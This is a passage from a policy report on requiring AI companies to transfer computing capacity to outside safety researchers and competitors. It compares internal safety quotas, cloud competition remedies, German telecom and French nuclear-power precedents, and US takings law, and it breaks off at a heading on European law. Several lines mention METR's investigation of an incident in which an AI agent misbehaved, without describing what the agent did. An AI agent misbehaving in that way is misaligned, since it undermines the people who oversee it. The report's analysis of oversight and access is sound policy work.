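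Pooling doesn't fully solve the problem METR had. An investigator who uses a rival's model to read the evidence avoids relying on the investigated company's own model, but the rival might benefit from a harsh report. An open-weight model on transferred machines is safer if it is good enough. CalCompute's organisers think open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones.

A duty set as a percentage would create a weaker conflict of interest. If universities received 5% of OpenAI's compute, they would get more whenever OpenAI grew and less if regulators slowed it down. Universities as a group might then lobby against rules that individual researchers supported. Requiring a fixed number of computing hours would avoid this.

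Mondaq reports that California's audit laws bar an auditor from carrying out a covered audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Free credits that a company gives at its own discretion could be such an interest. Compute that the company must provide by law, through an agency that chooses the recipient, would be much easier to defend.

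### Safety spending inside companies

Several proposals would increase safety research without requiring companies to transfer anything to outside researchers. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In a statement that autumn, Chinese and Western scientists asked leading developers to spend at least the same share, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion, so the outside researchers would have depended on public money.

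A company could reach a one-third budget share by hiring hundreds of safety researchers while giving them very little of its compute. OpenAI's 20% pledge did specify compute, but it was also a promise about the company's internal work.

Suppose the company with 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example uses half of them for research. If safety gets 6% of research compute, the share Anthropic measured in one week of July 2026, the company's safety staff have 3,000 accelerators. A minimum of one third of research compute would give them about 16,700. Transferring 5% of all the company's accelerators to outside safety researchers would give those researchers 5,000, more than the company's safety staff had before but far fewer than the staff would have under the minimum.

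The internal minimum is practical because the company's staff already have the newest models, the training data and colleagues who know how the systems work. Their findings can also change a model before its release. But the company decides what counts as safety, and it has a strong incentive to define it broadly. TNW reports that OpenAI spends 20% of its compute on monitoring its own systems. This monitoring may prevent serious harm, but if it counted as research, OpenAI could meet much of a one-third quota without running any new safety experiments.

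OpenAI reports that its staff's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. The company made this increase voluntarily, without a quota, and could reverse it.

Outside researchers have less access than company staff but are freer to ask unwelcome questions. A company is unlikely to use thousands of accelerators to show that its main safety method fails, whereas an independent institute might build its reputation on such a result. This is a good reason to require a transfer as well as an internal minimum. If a law let one count towards the other, most companies would choose internal use.

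### What outsiders need besides compute

Accelerators alone are enough for some safety research. For other work they are almost useless without access to a particular model.

| Research | Form of compute | What else the researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Train small models to learn how deception develops | A modest cluster | Public data |
| Search for dangerous abilities in a released model | Model use | Permission to test without the usual safeguards |
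| Study how a leading model works internally | Connected accelerators with plenty of memory | The model's weights |
| Find out why an agent misbehaved | Model use and machine time | The exact model, logs, training data and staff who can explain them |
| Test a safety method at the largest scale | A large connected cluster | Training software and experienced engineers |

A university can do the work in the first row on machines that a government rents. The work in the other rows depends increasingly on the developer. After the Hugging Face incident, The Decoder reports, METR called for independent investigations in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. A right to 5,000 accelerators wouldn't give those experts access to the models or the data.

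A shortage of people also limits outside research. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to do the reading. Another $400,000 of credits would have let the model read more, but it would also have given the investigators more of the model's conclusions to check. A company may also need to assign an engineer for several weeks to explain its logs, and it is usually most reluctant to spare its best-informed engineers.

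Giving outsiders the weights of an unreleased model creates a security risk. A law could reduce it by letting the researchers work inside the company's data centre. The company would load the model onto the transferred accelerators, and the researchers would run their own experiments there and take away only their results. Security staff would have to inspect what the researchers took out, so the law would also need an independent referee to stop the company from withholding an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

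## Compute for competitors

Unlike a university, an AI start-up that rents chips from Google is often also a competitor, because Google sells its own models. The case for requiring cloud providers to serve such rivals depends on whether the providers have a reason to withhold capacity and whether the rivals could get it elsewhere.

### Why a cloud provider might favour its own models

A cloud provider with its own AI laboratory has the strongest incentive to refuse to sell compute to rivals when compute is scarce. For example, a rival developer might offer $4 for an accelerator-hour that would earn the provider's laboratory only $3.50. If the rival would use the hour to win customers from the provider's models, costing the provider $1 in profit, the sale is worth $3 and the provider does better to refuse. But if the rival can rent the same hour from another company, the provider loses the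 $1 either way and does better to sell.

Some evidence suggests that providers ration capacity in this way. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, that a large cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a major AI developer that was its partner. *Startups sufocadas*, an April 2026 report by the Brazilian news outlet Exame, described Microsoft and Amazon directing Nvidia chips to internal teams and large corporate customers. Microsoft wanted customers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 for a year, which would cost about $36 million at the hourly price of $4.08 per chip that The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* gives for that spring.

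These practices don't prove that providers want to harm rivals. One customer with 1,000 chips is cheaper to serve than fifty with 20 each, and the provider's own products may earn more. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) acknowledges that combining chips, cloud and models in one company can improve performance, and that outsiders struggle to tell a company's technical reasons from its commercial ones.

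### Four remedies

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators. Its own laboratory uses 60,000, customers rent the other 40,000, and a start-up asks for 5,000.

| Remedy | What the provider must do | What the start-up gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Offer outsiders the same terms as its own laboratory | A place in the queue |
| Duty to supply | Meet every reasonable request | 5,000 accelerators, once the provider buys more or takes some from other users |
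| Reserved share of 5% | Keep 5,000 accelerators for independent developers | Up to 5,000, depending on how many others qualify |
| Separation | Split the cloud business from the laboratory | A chance to bid against a laboratory that no longer owns the machines |

Requiring a provider to treat its own laboratory and outside customers equally doesn't create spare capacity. Contracts for 4,000 accelerators might end in a quarter when the provider's laboratory wants another 20,000 and a start-up wants 5,000. Dividing the 4,000 in proportion to those requests gives the start-up 800, which isn't enough to train its model. If the provider sold the 4,000 to the highest bidder instead, the start-up might get none.

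A duty to supply is stronger, but a new data centre can take years to build. Until then, the provider can meet the start-up's request only by taking machines from someone else, so the law has to specify whose. A reserved share settles this in advance. It is also the only one of the four options that sets a percentage, so it is the closest to the compute-transfer obligations in earlier sections.

Separation removes the motive to favour the laboratory but doesn't add any machines. The newly independent laboratory would probably sign a long contract for the 60,000 accelerators it already used.

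### Proposals to regulate or break up the cloud

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman want to treat cloud computing as a utility, like electricity. They favour separation and compare it to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying goods that they had an interest in. A regulator can easily see whether a railway owns a coal mine, but to check that the railway treats every mine equally, it must examine the prices and service each one gets. Customers may also be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

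But an independent cloud company could still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore see equal-access rules, with published prices and in some cases rates set by a regulator, as a useful addition to separation. They would consider similar rules for chip designers and manufacturers, at least while chips are scarce. They also support a public cloud as an alternative to private ones.

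Ramzanali's paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator turns many of these ideas into a draft bill. Cloud providers would have 12 months to give up any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, though they could keep AI that only improves their own operations. The ban would also cover stakes that give a provider sensitive information about an AI developer or influence over its strategy, so it could apply to investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI.

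The bill also prohibits discrimination between "similarly situated" customers in access, price and quality. When supply is limited, a provider couldn't favour companies it owns, invests in or has a partnership with. This would address the conduct the FTC found. But it wouldn't stop a provider from favouring an unrelated bank over a start-up unless the two were similarly situated. A provider could argue that a customer who wants 20,000 chips for five years is in a different situation from one who wants 500 for three months.

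Two details of the bill could work against wider access. It prohibits cloud credits, because they can tie young companies to one provider. Read literally, the ban would also stop the donations of credits that help supply the National AI Research Resource. The bill also exempts private clouds, meaning machines that a company uses only for itself. Ramzanali gives Meta's data centres as an example and argues that the exemption makes the rules easier to administer. But start-ups can't buy compute from companies that rent none out, and the exemption would leave that unchanged.

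The Open Markets Institute, a US think tank that campaigns against monopolies, calls in *Engineering the Cloud Commons* for a dedicated regulator, access for all customers on fair terms, and the sale of the dominant companies' cloud businesses. It also wants governments to buy less from the three largest providers and to fund public compute for researchers and start-ups.

For Europe, von Thun and Colville's *Taming the Hyperscalers* proposes a formal duty to provide access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, followed by a move towards separation. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) contrasts the cloud with energy and telecommunications, where EU law already requires companies to separate infrastructure from services and let third parties use their networks. Neither these proposals nor the American ones reserve a fixed percentage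 of capacity for competitors.

### The case for more targeted action

Two 2025 papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, argue that such broad rules are premature. Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) points out that AI developers can rent from the three largest providers, other general providers such as Oracle, or specialists such as CoreWeave. They can also buy their own machines or use public supercomputers.

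The paper lists which of five cloud companies each of 13 AI developers used. Eight used more than one, and OpenAI rented from Oracle and CoreWeave despite its close partnership with Microsoft. A provider that refused to serve these developers would probably lose business to a competitor.

This is good evidence that large developers had choices in 2025. It is weaker evidence about small ones, because most companies on the list had already raised a lot of money. Eleven of the 13 also used at least one of the three largest providers, and Meyers and Bourreau report that those three win almost all new AI projects in the public cloud. The papers also came out before the shortage of 2026, and having five possible suppliers doesn't help a start-up if none of them has spare capacity.

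In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (2025), Meyers and Bourreau recommend examining suspicious conduct case by case. Favouring its own products can help a company launch a risky service, and does little harm if customers can go elsewhere. They would look closely at exclusive partnerships and monitor discounts that might make it hard for customers to leave. They also support the EU's ban on charges for switching to another cloud provider, which takes full effect on 12 January 2027. The ban makes switching cheaper, but customers still have to find a provider with spare capacity.

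Case-by-case enforcement is slow compared with AI development. If an investigation takes three years, a start-up that couldn't train its model will probably have closed before the authority reaches a decision. That is the best argument for setting some rules in advance. But a ban on favouring affiliates during a shortage would be such a rule, and it would be much less disruptive than breaking up the companies.

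### What competition law already requires

A start-up that sued for access today would probably lose in the United States. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen, where the larger company ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival and wouldn't sell it lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Court later described that case as at or near the limit of antitrust liability. The start-up would also have to prove monopoly power, which is difficult when even Amazon, the largest cloud provider, has less than a third of the market.

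EU law is somewhat more open to such claims, but also starts by asking whether the provider is dominant. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, which concerned home delivery of newspapers, a dominant company's refusal is illegal only if:

- it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that wants access;
- the refusal has no objective justification;
- access is indispensable, so there is no realistic alternative.

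To meet the last condition, the start-up has to show that building a data centre would be uneconomic even for a company as large as the provider. Showing that it is too small to build its own is not enough.

In 2025 the Court relaxed this test for platforms that a dominant company developed for others to use. The case concerned Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car displays. The easier test might cover a cloud provider that already serves outside customers, but probably not a developer that keeps all its machines for itself. Unlike adding an app to Android Auto, however, renting out an accelerator leaves one fewer for everyone else, so a provider with no free machines would have a strong argument that its refusal was justified.

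### A German mobile network sells part of its capacity

In 2014 Telefónica Deutschland bought E-Plus, which reduced the number of German mobile networks from four to three. The European Commission approved the merger on condition that Telefónica sell up to 30% of the combined network's capacity to one to three competitors that had no networks of their own. This duty was attached to permission to merge rather than to a subsidy, and Telefónica could have avoided it by abandoning the merger.

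Companies without a network usually pay the network owner for each minute or gigabyte that their customers use. Under the Commission's design, a buyer paid a fixed amount for a share of capacity, however much of it the buyer used. A company that pays €2 for each gigabyte can't profitably sell one for €1.50. But if it has already paid €10 million for a block of capacity, an extra gigabyte costs it almost nothing until the block is full, so it gains by selling at €1.50. The Commission expected this to encourage buyers to cut prices and attract customers quickly.

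Only one company, Drillisch, bought capacity. It committed to 20% of the network's, phased in over five years, with an option on another 10%. United Internet, a German internet company, combined Drillisch with its own mobile business, 1&1, in 2017. 1&1 argued with Telefónica about prices for years before accepting an improved offer in 2021, after the Commission became involved.

The evidence on consumer prices is mixed. In a 2018 study, BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, compared prices after mergers in Germany, Austria and Ireland. It found signs that some new customers paid more than they would have without the mergers, though results varied by type of user and period. That suggests the capacity sale didn't fully replace the competition from E-Plus, though it may still have limited price increases.

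A fourth network eventually appeared. 1&1 bought radio frequencies in 2019 and launched mobile services on its own network in December 2023. Its existing customers gave it a reason to build, and the merger conditions also included help for a company that wanted to become a network operator. It is hard to know how much the capacity sale contributed. Nine years would also be a long wait for a new competitor in AI, because most of the chips from the start of that period would be obsolete by the end.

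### France makes EDF sell nuclear power to its rivals

French law went further and compelled the electricity company EDF to sell power to its competitors. From July 2011 until the end of 2025, EDF had to offer them up to 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear output a year, about a quarter of what its reactors then produced. The price was €42 per megawatt-hour from 2012. The scheme was called ARENH, the French abbreviation for regulated access to historic nuclear electricity. EDF had built its reactors as a state monopoly, and no competitor could realistically have built a similar fleet.

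Competitors could choose each year whether to buy. This gave them a valuable option:

| Market price per MWh | What a competitor does | Gain from buying all 100 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| €30 | Buys on the market | None |
| €50 | Buys from EDF at €42 | €0.8 billion |
| €200 | Buys from EDF at €42 | €15.8 billion |

Competitors followed this logic. They requested no electricity for 2016 because market prices were low when they made their choices. They requested about 133 TWh for 2019 and 160 TWh for 2022. Because these requests exceeded the limit, each competitor received only part of what it wanted, about 62% in 2022, and had to buy the rest at market prices. When prices collapsed during the 2020 pandemic, some competitors went to court to suspend purchases they had already agreed to make.

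The scheme cost EDF the most when the company could least afford it. In 2022 technical problems cut its nuclear output to 279 TWh, so the 100 TWh rose from about a quarter of production to more than a third. To limit the rise in customers' bills, the government also made EDF sell almost 20 TWh more at €46.20 per MWh. EDF had to buy the same amount back from its competitors at about €257 per MWh. No electricity needed to move, and the exchange transferred about €4 billion from EDF to its competitors, which were supposed to pass the benefit on to customers.

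EDF argued for years that €42 per MWh was too low to maintain its reactors. The price didn't rise with inflation, and in 2023 the French energy regulator estimated that nuclear power would cost about €61 per MWh between 2026 and 2030. But France's national auditor concluded in 2022 that EDF's nuclear revenue had covered its costs over the previous decade, since EDF sold most of its output at other prices.

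Competition grew, but mainly in selling electricity rather than producing it. Cheap access to EDF's electricity helped its competitors win customers, and the share of households they supplied rose from about one in twenty when the scheme began to more than one in four a decade later. But it did not make them able to survive on their own. They built few power stations that could replace what they bought from EDF, and several small suppliers left the market when prices soared in 2021 and 2022.

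### Setting a price for rivals' compute

A fixed price for accelerator-hours would create the same option as ARENH, because rents can change even faster than electricity prices did before 2021. The Decoder reports that the rent for a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. A legal right for competitors to buy 10 million hours at the first price would have been worth $13.3 million at the end of that period. If rents had fallen instead, the competitors could have bought elsewhere and left the provider with the machines.

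The German design reduces this problem by making the buyer pay in bad years too. In the next example, an accelerator-hour costs the provider $2.50, including the chip. Rents are equally likely to be $5 or $1, and the law covers 20% of the machines.

| Rule for the 20% | Average revenue per hour if rents are $5 | Average revenue per hour if rents are $1 | Expected profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
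| No obligation | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Competitors may buy at $2.50 | $4.50 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Competitors must pay $2.50 | $4.50 | $1.30 | $0.40 |
| Competitors must pay $3.00 | $4.60 | $1.40 | $0.50 |

The option halves the provider's expected profit, even though competitors always pay enough to cover its costs when they buy. A firm commitment at the expected rent of $3 leaves expected profit unchanged. The provider still cannot refuse a rival, which is the purpose of the rule.

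Start-ups may struggle to make such a commitment. At $3 an hour, 5,000 accelerators cost $131 million a year, and a start-up whose product failed would still owe the money. Drillisch, by contrast, was an established company with paying customers. A government could guarantee part of the payment, but taxpayers would bear some of the risk. Shorter commitments would also help, but the provider would want a higher price.

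### Resale

ARENH's rules were meant to stop competitors from buying cheap electricity and selling it back to the market. A company could buy an amount based on its French customers' consumption, and had to pay money back if it had asked for too much. Some companies still got around these rules. In 2024 the energy regulator's sanctions committee fined a supplier that had obtained cheap power for its customers, raised its prices so that many of them left, and profited from the electricity it no longer needed.

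Resale would be even more tempting with compute. A start-up entitled to 5,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour could earn about $110 million a year by renting them out at $5, without developing any AI. Resale would also be harder to detect than with electricity, which is metered at every household, because a start-up could give its tenant an account and describe the tenant's work as its own. A law could require the start-up to return the difference between the market and regulated prices for any hours it resold. Setting the regulated price close to the market price would leave much less to gain from resale.

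### Who would still invest?

ARENH is a poor guide to how a transfer would affect investment by AI companies. EDF's reactors already existed, and the state owned most of the company throughout and all of it from 2023, so EDF couldn't easily invest elsewhere. Most of the compute that a transfer law would cover in three years doesn't exist yet. If providers expect to sell a fifth of it below market value, they may build less or build in another country, and the shortage would hurt the start-ups too.

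The rule would also affect how much competitors invest. A start-up that can always rent cheaply from Google has little reason to finance its own data centre or sign a long contract with a smaller cloud company. The rule is meant to increase competition, but those smaller companies could lose customers because of it. Access that shrinks every year on a published schedule would give start-ups time to grow and a reason to find other suppliers. This approach would work better for a company that needs one large training run to prove its product than for one that will always need cheap machines.

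### Rapid obsolescence

A megawatt-hour from an old reactor is as useful as one from a new reactor, so France could define EDF's duty in megawatt-hours for more than fourteen years. In that time an AI company would probably replace its accelerators two or three times, so a duty tied to one chip model would need regular updating.

The German rule is a better model here, because a percentage of a network's capacity grows as the owner improves the network. A percentage of a cloud provider's current fleet would grow in the same way. Competitors would also need new chips as soon as the provider's own laboratory got them. A university could tolerate a year's delay, but a rival developer would always be training its models on the previous generation of chips.

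## Whether governments may compel a transfer

No court is known to have ruled on a duty to transfer compute, so judges would have to reason by analogy from cases about raisins, farms, building permits and television. In the United States and the European Union, the outcome would depend mainly on what the company gets in return and whether it can refuse.

Suppose a government wants the use of 5,000 of a company's 100,000 accelerators for a year. It could try four designs:

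- Free surrender. The company must give a public research body the machine time for nothing.
- Compulsory sale. The company must rent out the machines at a price that a regulator sets.
- Permit condition. The company can build or run its data centre only if it provides the capacity.
- Tax condition. The company gets a tax break if it provides the capacity, and pays the normal tax if it doesn't.

Legal scholars have mostly written about related questions. Musser (2026) asks in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* whether governments must compensate AI companies for making them publish trade secrets. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search. Lu's argument could limit how closely a government monitors the recipients of transferred compute, but it doesn't settle whether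 a government can make a company supply the machines.

### Taking property without paying for it

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment allows governments to take private property for public use only if they pay "just compensation", which is normally the market value. When a government takes property or gives somebody else the right to use it, which lawyers call a per se taking, it usually has to pay, however small the owner's loss and however good the cause.

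If the government only restricts what owners do with their property, courts generally use a more lenient test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about a planned office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Musser explains that judges consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations, and whether it resembled an outright seizure. A company fighting a transfer law would therefore argue that the law seizes its property, while the government would argue that it regulates a service.

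### The raisin case

The leading case on requiring owners to hand over a percentage of their goods is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices stable, a federal committee could order growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. It demanded 47% in 2002–03 and 30% the next year. The committee owned these raisins and could export them, sell them to federal agencies or give them to charity. Growers received any remaining profit, which was less than their production costs in one of those years and nothing in the other.

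Marvin and Laura Horne refused to take part. When the government sent trucks for the raisins, the Hornes wouldn't let them in. The government fined them about $484,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The U.S. Supreme Court cancelled both, and eight of the nine justices agreed that the programme took the growers' property.

The government lost on three points that would also matter for compute. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as fully as land, so it should cover accelerators. It held that the seizure was still a taking even though the Hornes might receive a share of the proceeds. It also rejected the argument that the Hornes had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins when they could have sold their grapes for wine, because permission to sell an ordinary product isn't a benefit that the government can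 exchange for part of the crop. If Congress made a company hand over 5,000 chips without compensation, the company would almost certainly win in court.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only justice who thought there was no per se taking, found the result odd because the government could have limited how many raisins growers sold, leaving them with a surplus they couldn't sell. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that under the Constitution, means matter as well as ends. By the same logic, an order to switch off 5,000 accelerators would probably face the lenient *Penn Central* test, while an order to lend them to a university might require full payment, even though the company would lose the same machine time either way.

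The Court doesn't treat an ordinary tax as a taking. At the $2.50 market rent assumed earlier, a year's use of 5,000 accelerators is worth about $110 million. Congress could tax the company that amount, but if it demanded the machine time instead, it might have to pay the company $110 million. A tax that the company could choose to pay in either cash or machine time would probably survive a takings challenge. A tax payable only in kind is more vulnerable to one, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the proposed tax in shares is a taking.

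### Is machine time like a raisin?

A company that provides machine time keeps its chips and gets their full use back when the year ends, whereas the Hornes would have lost their raisins for good. But a taking can be temporary. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and later returned it. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for its customer routes as well as for the use of the plant. Relying on that case, an AI company might claim more than market rent if it lost customers because of the transfer.

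*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) helps companies too. A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a per se taking, Tovar Jensen reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Says Regulation Granting Unions Access to Private Farms*. The farmers had lost the right to keep the organisers out, even though the organisers took nothing away. The limited hours affected only how much the state would owe. A company could argue that a right to use its whole cluster for 18 days a year (5% of the time) would also be a per se taking.

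The government would reply that nobody enters the data centre, since the recipient sends instructions over a network and the company's own staff run the machines. No court has decided whether such remote use counts as a physical occupation of a chip. The company has a decent argument that it does, because the recipient's program fills the chip's memory and keeps the owner's work off it. In *Loretto* (1982), the Court found a taking when New York made landlords accept small cable television boxes on their buildings. It warned that the state's argument would also have let governments requisition apartments as offices, which seems similar to requiring a company to set aside 5% of a data centre.

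A cloud provider would have a weaker case that a compelled transfer is a taking than a company that uses its machines only for its own work. In *Cedar Point*, the Court distinguished the farms from a shopping centre that California had required to admit people collecting signatures, because the shopping centre was already open to the public. Amazon rents accelerators to anyone who can pay, so a duty to accept one more customer resembles the shopping centre rule. A developer that has never had an outside customer is more like the farms, so the same law could be a taking for it even if it is ordinary regulation for Amazon.

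Requiring a company to submit to audits is easier to defend than requiring it to give others access to its chips. Howe (2021), in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access to employees is unconstitutional*, notes that the government may still require inspections as a condition of permits and licences. A regulator could probably use such a condition to count a company's chips, even if it couldn't give them to someone else.

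These rules may also be less rigid than they sound. Echeverria argues that many of the Court's decisions on physical takings, including *Horne*, weigh several factors. A court might therefore allow a small, temporary demand for computing time if the public purpose were urgent. Even so, a legislature that demanded free machine time would take a large legal risk, particularly with companies that don't rent out their machines.

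### Compulsory sale

Most of the legal problem goes away if the company is paid enough. American governments have long regulated what railways and electricity companies charge, and courts normally intervene only if a company's overall return is too low. A duty on cloud providers to serve customers at reasonable prices would fit this tradition.

The closest rulings on price concern electricity poles, which cable television companies use to carry their wires. In *FCC v. Florida Power* (1987), the Supreme Court let regulators cut the rent for space on the poles. It found no per se taking because the law didn't then force electricity companies to accept the wires. After Congress made access compulsory, a federal appeals court held in *Alabama Power v. FCC* (2002) that paying the owner the extra cost of hosting a wire was enough compensation, unless the pole was full and the owner had another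 buyer or a better use for the space.

That rule would work quite well for accelerators. The company would receive little more than the cost of electricity, about 14 cents an hour, for a chip that would otherwise sit idle, but would be compensated for its full loss on a chip it needs. A single low price set by a regulator would therefore be legally safer during a glut than during a shortage, when recipients most need the machines.

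A paid transfer must also be for "public use". In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private redevelopment project because the city expected economic benefits. Helping start-ups compete would probably meet that standard. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Horne* for a narrower rule, under which the government would have to use the property itself or give the public a legal right to use it. Under his rule, a transfer to a public research facility would be much more likely to qualify than a transfer to a single start-up.

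### Priority orders for national defence

The US government already has some power to make companies sell. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept certain orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress must periodically renew most of these powers.

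The government still has to pay for what it orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a buyer who won't meet its usual prices and terms, but it can't charge priority customers more than comparable customers. A priority order for 5,000 accelerators would therefore cost about as much as renting them normally. It would help an agency that had the money but couldn't find a connected cluster.

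Those rules also normally let a company reject orders for something it produces only for its own use and has never sold. A cloud provider that rents out accelerators couldn't use this exception, but a developer with no outside customers might, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise. The government could buy new chips instead. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that a president could use the Act to acquire and pay for accelerators for a public cloud, because AI research has uses in defence and renewable energy. Priority for university research with no connection to either would be harder to justify.

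### Reserved satellite channels

The strongest American precedent for a duty to provide capacity comes from satellite television. In 1992 Congress required satellite operators to reserve between 4% and 7% of their channels for non-commercial educational or informational programmes. The FCC, which regulates American broadcasting, set the share at 4%. An operator with 175 channels, the number DirecTV claimed in 1996, would have had to reserve seven.

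The law set a percentage, a base, outside recipients and a regulated price, which are nearly all the elements a compute-transfer obligation needs. Operators could charge at most half the direct cost of providing a channel, and that cost couldn't include the revenue they would have earned from a commercial broadcaster. If an accelerator-hour cost $1.20 to supply, the same formula would limit its price to 60 cents, about a quarter of the assumed market rent.

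A trial court struck down the reservation, but a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision in *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), relying heavily on scarcity. International agreements had given the United States only 32 channels at each of eight positions in orbit, and the government had just auctioned the last licence for $682.5 million. The judges considered it reasonable to attach a condition to the use of such a scarce, publicly owned resource.

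They also thought the burden was small. An operator could use the reserved channels for anything it liked until an educational broadcaster needed them. The government didn't choose the programmes' viewpoints, and the aim was to give viewers access to a wider range of information. A compute law could copy the rule on unused channels by letting the company use the reserved accelerators until a recipient was ready for them.

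But the operators in *Time Warner* argued that the reservation violated the First Amendment, and the judges never decided whether it took the operators' property. The ruling also came 19 years before *Horne*. It is good evidence that Congress can require an industry that uses public airwaves to reserve a percentage of its capacity, but much weaker evidence that Congress can require the same of a company that uses its own chips without paying for the capacity.

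The scarcity argument was controversial even for satellites. Five judges of the D.C. Circuit wanted the full court to rehear the case, and wrote that satellite television was nowhere near as scarce as conventional broadcasting had been in 1969. A data centre doesn't need a broadcasting licence, and although its chips may be scarce, they come from private suppliers. The comparison would be closer for a data centre on federal land, where the government could reserve a share of capacity in the lease.

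### Conditions on permits

A city that can refuse a building permit can also attach conditions to it, but only if the conditions relate to the reasons it could have refused. In *Nollan* (1987), California wouldn't let a family replace their beach house unless they let the public walk across their property. In *Dolan* (1994), a city would let a shop owner expand only if she gave up land for flood control and a path for pedestrians and cyclists. The Supreme Court ruled for the owners both times.

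The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) explains the two tests that came out of those cases:

- Essential nexus. The condition must serve the same public interest that would justify refusing the permit.
- Rough proportionality. The owner must not have to give up more than is needed to deal with the project's effects.

George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put a small prefabricated house on his land. California's courts refused to apply the Supreme Court's tests for permit conditions because the county had set the fee by legislation for all new buildings. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the tests also apply to fees set by legislation, and sent the case back. It did not decide whether the fee was too high or how closely a fee for a whole class of buildings has to match the effects of each building.

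The Court illustrated the nexus test with a planning commission that won't issue a building permit unless the owner lets it hold its holiday party in her backyard. Requiring her to pay for the party at a pub instead would be just as improper. Requiring a data centre to give 5% of its accelerators to a university seems very similar, because it does nothing about the data centre's noise, water use or demand for electricity. The city would have a much better case for making the company pay for a new substation, or perhaps for making it reserve a few accelerators to forecast demand on the local grid.

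The outcome for a licence to operate an AI system is harder to predict, because *Nollan* and *Dolan* concern land. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that made pesticide companies submit valuable test data before they could sell their products. Musser explains that the government owed compensation for reusing the data to approve competitors' products, at least for the period when the law had promised secrecy. Without such a promise, the government had more freedom to reuse the data. In *Horne*, the Court described *Monsanto* as involving a condition on a permit to sell hazardous chemicals and refused to extend its reasoning to raisins.

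A licence for a model that could help people build biological weapons might resemble the pesticide permit, whereas a licence to run any data centre would be closer to the raisin rule. Even for the model licence, the government would have to explain why the company should give up computing time to get it. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether a government can demand property rights in return for a licence.

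Legislators could limit the damage from losing such a case by giving companies a way to claim compensation. Musser describes a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that failed entirely because it offered no compensation, while the pesticide law, which sent disputes about value to arbitration, survived. A transfer law with a similar procedure might cost the government more than it expected, but a court would have less reason to strike it down entirely.

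### Conditions on tax breaks

A tax break is the easiest of the four designs to defend, because the company can turn it down and still build. The New Jersey credit works this way, as would an American version of Brazil's Redata. The main concern behind *Nollan* and *Dolan* is that a government will use its power to forbid construction as leverage, and a tax break doesn't use that power.

A recent dispute over drug prices suggests that courts will accept even very unequal bargains as voluntary. A 2022 law lets Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, negotiate the prices of some drugs. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Bristol Myers Squibb (2025) argued that it had no real choice. If it refused to sell its drug Eliquis at the government's price, it would owe up to $1 billion a day unless it withdrew all its medicines from Medicare and Medicaid, which together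 make up about half the American market.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled against the company in September 2025. It held that "economic hardship is not equivalent to legal compulsion" in takings cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J, Bristol Myers Lose Bid to Revive Suit Over Drug Price Talks* (2025). IPWatchdog's *Split Third Circuit Upholds Medicare Price Negotiation Program Under Biden IRA* (2025) reports that the companies were free to stop doing business with the government if they disliked its prices, and that one judge dissented.

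By comparison, a company that gives up a tax credit loses very little. A government could abuse this approach by imposing an enormous tax on accelerators and exempting only companies that transferred 5% of their accelerators. The drug case gives such a tax some support, but a court that agreed with the dissenting judge could treat it as a penalty for refusing to transfer.

### The European test

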